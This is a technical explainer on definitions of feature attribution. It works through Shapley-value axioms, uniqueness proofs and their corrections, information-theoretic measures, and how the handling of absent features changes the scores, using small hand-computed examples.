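# Axiomatic, information-theoretic and activation-based definitions of feature attribution

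## What it means for an input feature to matter

Feature attribution scores each input of a machine-learning model by how much it mattered, either to one prediction or to the model's behaviour as a whole. A bank whose model turns down a loan application might use it to find out whether income, age or existing debt weighed most against the applicant. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute these scores, and the methods often produce conflicting scores for the same prediction. Some of the conflict comes from approximation and noise, but much of the rest arises because the methods define "mattered" differently. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that "importance" covers several distinct notions of relevance, and that a feature can matter under one of them and not at all under another.

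### Models, neurons and gradients

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of numbers, and returns a single number $f(x)$, the prediction. Each number in the list is the value of a feature. For a loan applicant, the features might be income, age and the number of open bank accounts; for a photograph, they are the brightness values of the pixels. When a model sorts inputs into classes, $f(x)$ is the score of one chosen class. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, assume nothing more about $f$, which could be a neural network or a collection of decision trees. A method that works on any $f$ is called model-agnostic.

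A neural network builds $f$ out of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, sums the results, adds a number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple curve. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* gives the example of the sigmoid, which maps any total into the range from 0 to 1. Another common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. For example, if a ReLU neuron has two inputs, both weights equal to 1, and a bias of −1, its activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both inputs are 1. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the activation is 0. If both are 0, the total is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

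The gradient of $f$ at $x$ lists, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. If a credit score equals 2 × income − 3 × debt, the gradient is (2, −3) for every applicant. For most models the gradient varies from input to input, and it can be misleading where the function is flat. When both inputs are 0, the ReLU neuron above has a gradient of zero in each, although switching both on would raise its activation to 1.

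### One prediction or many, the model or the data

A local score explains the prediction for one input, while a global score describes the whole model or the process that generated the data. The two can easily differ. For example, income might make little difference to most applicants but still have caused one application to be rejected.

A less obvious difference between methods is whether they study one trained model or what a new model can learn without the feature. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a data set of daily bicycle rentals, which has 731 observations and 12 features such as temperature, season and wind speed. A hypothetical data scientist trains a random forest (an average over many decision trees) that accounts for 90% of the variance on held-out data, and computes two global importance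 scores for each feature. Permutation importance shuffles the feature's values and measures how much the existing model's error rises. Leave-one-covariate-out trains a new model without the feature and compares the two models' errors. Both scores place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data among the top six, but in different orders. Both orders can be correct, because shuffling temperature raises the error of a forest that relies heavily on it, whereas a retrained forest may be able to recover most of the same information from the season.

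*Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic importance, which belongs to the data-generating process, from importance for a fitted prediction rule. In simulations with a known process, measures of the two agreed on the rough size of a feature's importance when the fitted model had the right form, but differed when a plain linear model was fitted to the same data. So a good fit narrows the gap, but users cannot assume there is none. Neither kind of importance is the same as a causal effect. Sarpong and Commey point out that attribution scores bear on causal questions, such as whether raising someone's income would make them more likely to repay, only under assumptions that users rarely state.

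### Information, measured in bits

Claude Shannon's information theory, which dates from the 1940s, gives a precise meaning to the idea that one thing tells us about another. As Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain it, learning a fact that rules out half of the probability yields one bit. An outcome of probability $p$ therefore carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, more for rare outcomes than for common ones. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is the average over all its outcomes:

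$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since its result is mostly predictable, and a two-headed coin has none.

Write $H(X \mid Y)$ for the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, after one has seen $Y$. The mutual information of $X$ and $Y$ is the drop in uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

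Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, describes it as what we learn about $X$ by observing $Y$. It is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and it equals zero exactly when the two quantities are independent. Correlation, by contrast, can be zero for two quantities that depend on each other in a curved way. Conditional mutual information applies the same subtraction to an observer who already knows some third quantity $Z$:

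$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z)$$

Suppose Ann and Ben each flip a fair coin out of sight, and a referee announces only whether the coins match. Ann's coin alone provides 0 bits of information about the announcement, because the chance of a match is 50% whichever way her coin lands. For an observer who has already seen Ben's coin, Ann's coin determines the announcement and so provides 1 bit. A photograph of Ann's coin would also provide 1 bit to an observer who has seen only Ben's coin, but 0 bits to one who has seen both coins. Extra knowledge can thus increase the information a feature provides or reduce it to zero, so the amount is undefined until we specify what else is known. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single importance score can give insight into more than one of these associations at once.

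### Three families of definition

Axiomatic definitions start from rules, called axioms, that attribution scores must satisfy. One is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus the output at a baseline, a reference input (or a distribution of them) that represents the features being absent. Another requires a score of zero for any feature the model never uses. With enough axioms, only one formula satisfies them all. The best-known such formula is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Many methods in this family use only the model's outputs, though some also use its gradients, and all of them require a choice about what counts as a feature being absent.

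Information-theoretic definitions measure how much a feature reduces uncertainty about an outcome, which may be the true answer in the data or the model's own prediction. If it is the true answer, the scores can be computed before a model is trained. Both versions require a probability distribution over inputs, because a feature carries information only if its value could have been different. The scores are in bits, and those of separate features need not sum to a meaningful total.

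Activation-based definitions use a network's internal activations, so they require access to its interior. Some turn the activations of a late layer into a heat map over an image. Others pass the output back through the layers to the inputs, using a fixed rule to divide it at each layer. A third approach is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a neuron's activation with another value and measures how the output changes. Under these definitions, two networks that compute exactly the same function may get different scores because they compute it in different ways.

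The three families of definitions overlap. The Shapley formula can divide bits of information among features instead of dividing a prediction, and some axiomatic methods use the same gradients as activation-based methods. The families differ in what justifies a score, which is a list of rules for axiomatic definitions, a measure of uncertainty for information-theoretic ones, and the workings of the network for activation-based ones.

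### Faithfulness, uniqueness and interpretability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a score reflects what the model depends on, so the term has little meaning until the kind of dependence is specified. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish a feature that has no effect on the output anywhere, one that has no effect in some neighbourhood of the given input, and one in which the model's slope is zero at a single point. The first condition implies the other two, but neither of them implies the first. For example, small changes to either input of the ReLU neuron have no effect when both inputs are near zero, but both inputs affect the output elsewhere. One might also consider only inputs that occur in practice, or the internal route by which a feature affects the output. Once the kind of dependence is specified, features without it should score zero and features with it should not. A stricter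 test is whether the size of the score predicts how far the output moves when the feature changes.

Uniqueness means that only one set of scores meets the stated requirements. Uniqueness theorems can settle less than they appear to. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list nine lines of work that build on Shapley's idea. These differ in how they use the model and the training data, and they produce very different scores, though the same uniqueness theorem can be cited for each. A fair test of uniqueness therefore has to count every choice a user must make before computing the scores, such as the baseline, data distribution or network layer. Even then, the scores are unique only for one trained model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

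A score is interpretable to a person if it lets them correctly conclude something definite about the model or the data, in a unit and against a comparison that they understand. A score of 0.2 might mean that a feature raised the predicted probability by 20 percentage points above that of an average applicant. It might instead mean a fifth of a bit of information, or support no conclusion except that it is more than 0.1. Plausibility is a poor substitute for interpretability, because a score can match intuition and still be wrong about the model. Yet practitioners in a study by Krishna and colleagues, as described by Ewald and colleagues, chose attribution methods largely by publication year or by whether the results matched their prior intuition.

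### A model with a feature it never reads

Consider a model with three features, small enough to work through by hand. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $X_3$ always equals $X_1$. The model outputs 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. It never reads $X_3$. As a network, it could be a single ReLU neuron with weights 1, 1 and 0 and a bias of −1. Only four inputs ever occur:

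| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1,1,1), for which the model outputs 1. Does $X_3$ matter?

The case for "no" is that changing the third entry from 1 to 0, with the rest left alone, still gives an output of 1. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a two-feature version, in which the model returns its first input and the second is always a copy of the first. They call the copy obviously irrelevant. They distinguish a feature of an object in the world from the number fed into the algorithm. However the features are related in the world, only the numbers fed in cause the output, and each number can be changed without changing the others. Sundararajan and Najmi add the practical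 worry that if fairness requires a model not to use a certain feature, and the model doesn't use it, a non-zero score would lead an auditor to believe that it does.

Yet $X_3$ predicts the output exactly as well as $X_1$ does. When either feature is 1, the output is 1 with probability one half, and when either is 0, the output is 0. A rival model that reads $X_2$ and $X_3$ but not $X_1$ would give the same output on all four inputs in the table, so no amount of data could distinguish the two models. Fairness can also be a reason to say that $X_3$ matters. If $X_1$ is an applicant's neighbourhood and $X_3$ is the applicant's race, the fact that the model never reads race is a weak defence. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this the indirect influence debate and cite redlining as its classic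 case.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right answer depends on the purpose, and they tested this with two versions of a Shapley score. The model-only version credits only the features the model uses, while the credit-sharing version also credits features correlated with them. On a set of peer-to-peer loans, they ranked each applicant's features by both versions and reset the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the model-only ranking. They then took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a sparse linear model. Here the credit-sharing ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because a sparse model tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and drop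 the others, even if they are true causes.

The loan result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the model-only score equals the change produced by resetting a feature to its average. The gene result is more informative, though Chen and colleagues found that the model-only score could achieve some of the same benefit with a less sparse model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Neither experiment rules out using the other score for the other purpose.

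Each answer also has a weakness. The "no" for $X_3$ relies on the model's output at (1,1,0), an input that never occurs. That is harmless when the whole formula is known, but a trained model has not been fitted to such inputs, and Kumar and colleagues object that its behaviour there may have little to do with the prediction in question. The "yes" relies on the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_3$, which is a fact about the population. If the same model were applied to a population where the two bits are independent, there would no longer be a reason to say that $X_3$ matters.

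## The Shapley value and the axioms that single it out

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$. For every group $S$ of players, $v(S)$ is the amount the group can earn without the others, and the empty group earns nothing. Axiomatic definitions of attribution start from the problem of dividing $v(N)$, the amount all the players earn together, among the individual players.

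Lloyd Shapley solved it in *A value for n-person games* (1953). Game theory assumed that players could put a value on any prospect they faced, and he wanted this to include the prospect of having to play a game. Feature attribution reuses his solution by treating the features as players. Then $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, minus its output when none are.

### Averaging over every order of arrival

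A player's marginal contribution to a group is the amount by which the group's earnings rise when the player joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. It usually depends on who is already there. Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one at a time, treat all $n!$ orders as equally likely, and give each player the average of what they add on arrival:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\right]$$

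Here $\pi$ runs over the orders, and $P_i^\pi$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. The sum contains many repeated terms, because a player's contribution depends on who came earlier but not on the sequence in which they came. A given set $S$ of earlier arrivals can line up in $|S|!$ ways, and the later arrivals in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. Collecting the repeats gives the formula in its more common form:

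$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

*Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2015) includes a three-player game small enough to work out by hand. No player earns anything alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 3, players 1 and 3 earn 1, players 2 and 3 earn 2, and all three earn 3. The table shows what each player adds for each order in which the players can join.

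| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The second formula gives the same answer. For player 1, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining player 2, 1/6 for joining player 3 and 1/3 for joining both. The contributions are 0, 3, 1 and 1, so the share is 0 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 1.

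### Why four axioms leave only one rule

Averaging over orders sounds fair, but so might other rules. The case for this one rests on a uniqueness theorem. Consider any rule that assigns every game a list of shares, and require it to satisfy four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same contribution to every group containing neither of them get equal shares.
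- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- Additivity: if a third game pays every group the sum of what two other games pay it, each player's share in the third game is the sum of their shares in the other two.

The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. In any order, the players' contributions add up to $v(N)$, because each contribution is the change in $v$ when that player joins, and $v$ starts at zero. Swapping two interchangeable players in every order exchanges their contributions, so their averages are equal. A null player contributes 0 in every order, so its share is 0. The formula is a weighted sum of values of $v$, so a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three axioms, as Shapley did, because he combined efficiency and the null player axiom into one.

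The proof that only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms uses simple games as building blocks. For a group $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ assigns 1 to every group that includes all of $T$ and 0 to every other group.

First, write the game as a sum of multiples of unanimity games. Give each single player the coefficient $d(\{i\}) = v(\{i\})$. Then work upwards through the larger groups, giving each one whatever its smaller subgroups have not already accounted for:

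$$d(T) = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} d(R)$$

By construction, $v(S)$ is the sum of $d(T)$ over all subsets $T$ of $S$, so $v = \sum_T d(T)\,u_T$. Game theorists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi. In the game above, the pairs have dividends of 3, 1 and 2, and the trio has a dividend of 3 − 6 = −3, because it is worth 3 while the pairs' dividends sum to 6. Airiau proves in *Cooperative Games Lecture 7* that the unanimity games form a basis for the space of all games, so this decomposition is unique.

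In a single block, $d(T)\,u_T$, players outside $T$ are null and get 0. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable and get equal shares. Efficiency makes the shares add up to $d(T)$, so each member of $T$ gets $d(T)/|T|$. This argument also holds for negative dividends.

Finally, add the blocks back together. Additivity forces the share in the whole game to be

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

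Every rule that satisfies the four axioms must produce these numbers. Player 1, for example, gets 3/2 + 1/2 − 3/3 = 1, as before. The Shapley value is known to satisfy the axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

The three-feature model from the previous section outputs 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1, regardless of $X_3$. For the input (1,1,1), with absent features set to 0, a group of features is worth 1 if it includes both $X_1$ and $X_2$, and 0 otherwise. This game is a single building block, the unanimity game for the first two features, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0). Setting absent features to 0 is one of several ways to represent absence, which the next section compares.

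### Young's route without additivity

In 1985 the economist Peyton Young proved that strong monotonicity can replace both additivity and the null-player axiom. Strong monotonicity requires that if a player contributes at least as much to every group in one game as in another, the player's share must be at least as large in the first game. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with efficiency and symmetry.

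The axiom implies that a player whose contributions are identical in two games must get the same share in both. Pintér's short proof uses this by changing the game in steps until all the players are interchangeable, keeping one player's contributions unchanged at each step. The game in the table is his own example and shows how this fixes player 2's share.

If players 1 and 3 together earn 2 instead of 1, and all three together earn 4 instead of 3, player 2 still adds 3 to player 1, 2 to player 3 and 2 to the two of them together, so player 2's share cannot change. Players 1 and 2 are now interchangeable. If players 1 and 2 together then earn 2 instead of 3, and the total for all three returns to 3, player 3's contributions stay as they were after the first change. All three players are now interchangeable, so each gets 1.

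Player 3 must also get 1 in the middle game, where the trio earns 4, which leaves 1.5 each for players 1 and 2. Player 2's share is the same in the original game, so player 2 gets 1.5 there too. A similar chain gives player 1 a share of 1, and efficiency leaves 0.5 for player 3.

### From games to models, and a missing axiom

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, carried Young's theorem over to machine learning and named the resulting scores SHAP. They considered explanations of the form

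$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods fitted this form, among them LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. Lundberg and Lee then asked for three properties. Local accuracy is completeness: the $\phi$'s must add up to the model's output. Missingness requires a score of 0 for a feature that is absent from the input being explained. Consistency is strong monotonicity for models, so if a model changes in such a way that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall.

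"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" states that, among additive feature attribution methods, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and that symmetry, the remaining axiom in Young's theorem, is redundant in this setting. It concludes that any additive method that does not use Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

The redundancy claim is false. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample in which the model multiplies three features, all equal to 1 in the input, and the features are almost always 0 in the data, so an absent feature counts as roughly 0. Suppose each feature's score is what it adds when the features are introduced in the fixed order $X_1, X_2, X_3$. The first two add almost nothing and the third adds almost everything, so the scores approach (0, 0, 1), whereas the Shapley scores approach 1/3 each.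 The fixed-order rule is still locally accurate, because the contributions along any order add up to the total. It is also consistent, because each score is one of the feature's own marginal contributions and cannot fall unless one of those contributions does. Missingness holds trivially, because it constrains only the scores of absent features and every feature here is present.

Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, traces the mistake to a step in Lundberg and Lee's supplementary proof where they swap two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds. Adding symmetry back without restrictions can conflict with the other axioms. Suppose each of two features would add 1 to the output if it were present, but only the first is present. Missingness gives the second feature a score of 0,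 symmetry then gives the first one 0 as well, and the scores no longer account for the output of 1. Van Batenburg therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present, and proves that these restricted axioms, together with local accuracy and missingness, single out the Shapley value.

He also corrects the formula that Lundberg and Lee printed, which computes its weights from the total number of features even when some are missing. In one of his three-feature examples, where one feature is missing, the printed formula gives scores that add up to 1, although the output has risen by 2. The corrected weights count only the features that are present. When every feature is present, as in the running example, the restrictions change nothing and the theorem is the same as Young's.

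The three-property version still appears in papers such as *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025). Omitting symmetry has led to a bad inference about rival methods, even though most people would accept symmetry if asked. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) concludes that Saabas values, a fast method that credits features along a decision tree's path, must violate consistency because they do not average over all orders. This does not follow, because a method that uses a single order fixed in advance does no averaging and is consistent. Saabas values may well violate consistency, but if so it is because their order comes from the tree and changes when the tree does.

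What has held up better is the method of computation. A model with 20 features has more than a million groups to evaluate, so exact scores soon become impractical. Lundberg and Lee showed that fitting $g$ to the model's outputs by weighted least squares recovers the Shapley values, provided a group of $s$ features out of $n$ gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full one, which forces the fit to match the model exactly on those two groups. In practice, the fit uses only a sample of groups and gives an approximation. Van Batenburg also gives a full proof of this result.

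### The axioms as premises about explanation

Shapley and Young proposed their axioms for dividing payoffs, so the axioms need a separate justification as requirements on an explanation. Some are easier to justify than others.

Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of the problem: if the aim is to apportion the difference between a prediction and a baseline, the parts should add up to that difference. Kumar and colleagues question this aim, arguing that people explain an event by contrasting it with one that did not happen, and that they prefer necessary causes. Their example, from the philosopher Peter Lipton, is a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. In a beetle with both mutations, the temperature was necessary but neither mutation was, so the temperature is the better explanation. The Shapley value also ranks the temperature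 first, with a score of 2/3 against 1/6 for each mutation. But efficiency and the other axioms together require it to give the mutations a third of the credit, whereas a contrastive explanation would leave them out.

Symmetry is less obviously right when the analyst knows something about how the features came about. If one feature causes another, an analyst may want to give the cause more credit even though the two are interchangeable in the game. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and colleagues that deliberately gives up symmetry by averaging only over orders in which causes arrive before their effects. Kumar and colleagues consider it a drawback that the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

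The null-player axiom is hard to fault as a statement about $v$, but $v$ depends on how absence is defined as well as on the model. Under some definitions, a feature the model never reads can still change $v(S)$, and the axiom then does not guarantee that feature zero attribution.

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify. Kumar and colleagues point out that the sum of two games has no particular meaning, and they quote Osborne and Rubinstein, whose game-theory textbook describes the axiom as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, other rules become possible, including one that gives null players nothing and divides the total equally among everyone else. Applied to the model $10x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1,1), with absent features set to 0, this rule gives each feature 5.5, whereas the Shapley scores are 10 and 1. Kumar and colleagues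 concede that a score needs something like additivity to be informative about a model that is itself a sum.

They complain that the Shapley value is just as uninformative about a product. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average 0, and absent features are averaged out. Either feature alone is worth 0, so each gets half of the output whatever their values. At the input (10, 0.1) the output is 1 and the scores are 0.5 and 0.5. Yet raising the second feature by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the first by 0.1 would add only 0.01. The example shows that the scores are unreliable as advice about what to change. It is not evidence against additivity, though, because the game is a multiple of a single unanimity game, so symmetry and efficiency alone determine the shares.

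Sundararajan and Najmi defend additivity by arguing that an attribution forces a linear summary onto a function, so it should preserve whatever linear structure the function already has. If a forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, one would expect its attributions to be the average of theirs. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms still single out the Shapley value when they are required to hold only on games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of $v$, the versions of the game in which only some of the players take part. One therefore doesn't have to explain what it means to add the games of two unrelated models.

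The third reply is Young's theorem, which shows that any rule satisfying efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity is the Shapley value and therefore additive. A critic of additivity has to reject one of those three axioms as well. The equal-division rule fails strong monotonicity. When the model changes from $10x_1 + x_2$ to $20x_1 + x_2$, the score of $x_2$ rises from 5.5 to 10.5 even though $x_2$ adds exactly 1 in both, so it would be odd to call the score an explanation of what $x_2$ did.

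### Rules that give up an axiom

Giving up efficiency while keeping the other three axioms allows, among other rules, the Banzhaf value. It replaces Shapley's weights with a plain average over all the groups a player could join:

$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

In the three-player game this gives 1.25, 1.75 and 0.75. These scores rank the players in the same order as Shapley's, but they add up to 3.75 while the players earn only 3, so a score is no longer a share of the total earnings. The two rules happen to agree on the running example.

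In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) propose keeping efficiency and relaxing the other axioms. They recommend two families of rules. One is the Weber set, which contains every rule that draws the order of arrival from a probability distribution and assigns each player their expected contribution. It includes the fixed-order rule and the proposal to let causes arrive first. Giving all orders equal probability produces the Shapley value. Il Idrissi and colleagues state that no other distribution does, but this is true only for up to three players. With four, drawing uniformly from just the 12 orders produced by an even number of swaps also gives the Shapley value.

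The Harsanyi set contains the rules that divide each group's dividend among its members in any proportions, as long as no proportion is negative. Equal proportions give the Shapley value. A fixed order gives each group's whole dividend to the last member to arrive, so the Harsanyi set includes the Weber set. It also includes rules that violate consistency, which Weber rules with fixed probabilities never do. Let player 1 in the three-player game take all of the dividends from the pairs it belongs to and none of the trio's. Player 1 then gets 3 + 1 = 4, more than the three players earn together. Now suppose player 1 becomes able to earn 1 alone, and its contributions to all other groups stay the same. Its dividends become 1 alone, 2 with player 2 and 0 with player 3, so its share falls to 3 even though it contributes more, which consistency forbids.

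Il Idrissi and colleagues accept such freedom because they think the choice of the value function $v$ matters more than the usual axioms, which govern only how a rule condenses the $2^n$ values of $v$ into $n$ scores. No rule can make up for a badly chosen $v$. In their view, efficiency is the only property an attribution must have, because it makes the scores sum to the quantity under study, and an analyst may choose the rest of the rule to suit the purpose.

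They give an example in which the choice of rule does matter. A model adds $X_1$ and $X_2$ and ignores $X_3$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$, and the task is to divide up the variance of the output. The Shapley shares are 34%, 50% and 16%. Proportional marginal effects, a rule that shares gains in proportion instead of equally, gives 50%, 50% and 0%. The second rule is better for an analyst who wants to detect features the model ignores.

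The defenders reply that anyone free to choose the rule can also choose the answer. In the running example, if $X_1$ always arrives before $X_2$, the scores are (0, 1, 0), and if $X_2$ always arrives first, they are (1, 0, 0). A lender with something to hide about $X_1$ could choose the order that gives it a score of zero and still satisfy efficiency, consistency and the null-player axiom. Symmetry rules this out, and equal probabilities are the natural choice for someone with no reason to favour any order. Il Idrissi and colleagues themselves note that the uniform distribution has maximum entropy. The reply is no longer persuasive when there is a documented reason for a particular order, such as a known causal sequence, but then the reason has to appear alongside the scores.

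The choice of rule does not affect the dispute about $X_3$. When absent features are set to 0, $X_3$ is a null player and its dividends are all 0, so every rule in the Weber and Harsanyi sets gives it 0. It can receive credit only under a different value function.

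## How absent features are filled in, and why Shapley scores differ

The uniqueness theorem starts from a value function, which a trained model does not come with. A credit model that takes income, age and debt has no output for an applicant whose age is unknown. To compute $v(S)$, an analyst must substitute something for the features outside $S$, and each substitute produces a different game with its own Shapley scores. Sarpong and Commey write that the choice of substitute is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 25 explanation methods that remove features and described 13 ways of removing them, from setting pixels to zero to training a separate model for every group of features.

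### Three ways to fill a gap

Write $x$ for the input to explain, $x_S$ for its values on the known features, and $\bar S$ for the absent features. The simplest substitute is a fixed baseline $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

In the running example, the model outputs 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1, and $X_3$ is a copy of $X_1$ that the model never reads. For the input (1,1,1), the baseline (0,0,0) gave scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0). The baseline (1,0,1) gives (0, 1, 0) because it already matches the input on $X_1$, so $X_2$ accounts for the whole change in output. Sundararajan and Najmi see a use for this in explaining a refused loan. The applicant can finish high school but cannot become younger, so a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero and directs attention to what the applicant can change. They concede that choosing a baseline is extra work, and that sometimes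 no single baseline is the obvious choice.

A random baseline avoids the choice by averaging over inputs $X$ drawn from the data:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

The resulting scores, usually called marginal Shapley values, are the average of the fixed-baseline scores. The running example has four equally likely baselines. The baseline (0,0,0) gives scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0,1,0) gives (1, 0, 0), (1,0,1) gives (0, 1, 0), and (1,1,1) gives (0, 0, 0), so the average is (0.375, 0.375, 0).

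Drawing the absent features jointly preserves their relations with one another but ignores their relation to the known ones. A variant draws each absent feature separately, which also breaks the relations among them. Suppose two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the average output is 0.5 with joint draws but 0.25 with separate ones, so the scores at (1,1) add up to 0.5 with joint draws and 0.75 with separate ones. Separate draws produce more unrealistic inputs, but the human analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated this variant the clearest.

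The third substitute respects what the known features imply about the absent ones. It averages the model's output over only those inputs that share the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

These are conditional Shapley values. The table gives the value of every group in the running example.

| Known features | Fixed baseline (0,0,0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
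| None | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $X_1$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_1, X_3$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $X_2, X_3$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley scores | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.375, 0.375, 0) | (1/6, 5/12, 1/6) |

The empty group is worth 1/4 in two of the columns, which is not a problem because the Shapley formula uses only differences. The marginal and conditional columns disagree in two rows, $X_3$ alone and $X_3$ with $X_2$. $X_1$ is always 1 when $X_3$ is 1, so the conditional average rises when $X_3$ becomes known. $X_3$ adds 1/4 to the empty group (weight 1/3), 1/2 to $X_2$ (weight 1/6) and nothing to the other groups, so its conditional score is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two kinds of score are equal when the features are independent, so the dispute between them is about correlated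 features.

### A score of 11.25 for a feature the model ignores

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which a feature that has no effect on a model's output gets the same conditional Shapley score as the feature that determines it. The model takes two features, $x$ and $y$, and returns $y^2$. In the data, the point (5,5) has a tiny probability, and (1,1) and (1,2) share the rest equally. The average output is therefore close to 2.5, while the output at (5,5) is 25, so the two features' scores must add up to about 22.5. Since (5,5) is the only point where $x = 5$ or $y = 5$, conditioning on either value raises the average output to 25. Whichever feature is added first therefore gets the full 22.5, and the other gets nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a score of about 11.25.

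This breaks no axiom of the Shapley value. The null-player axiom applies to $v$, and $x$ is not a null player in $v$ because it adds 22.5 to the empty group. It is a dummy in $f$, since changing it never changes the output, but the conditional expectation builds $v$ from both the model and the data, so a property of the model alone need not hold for $v$. With a fixed baseline, a feature that never affects $f$ cannot change $v$ either, so its score is zero, and it stays zero when averaged over many baselines.

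Sundararajan and Najmi therefore restate the axioms as requirements on $f$. Fixed-baseline Shapley is the only method that meets these requirements and two further conditions. Changing a feature's units must not change its score, and if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. The theorem takes the baseline as given, so the user must still choose one.

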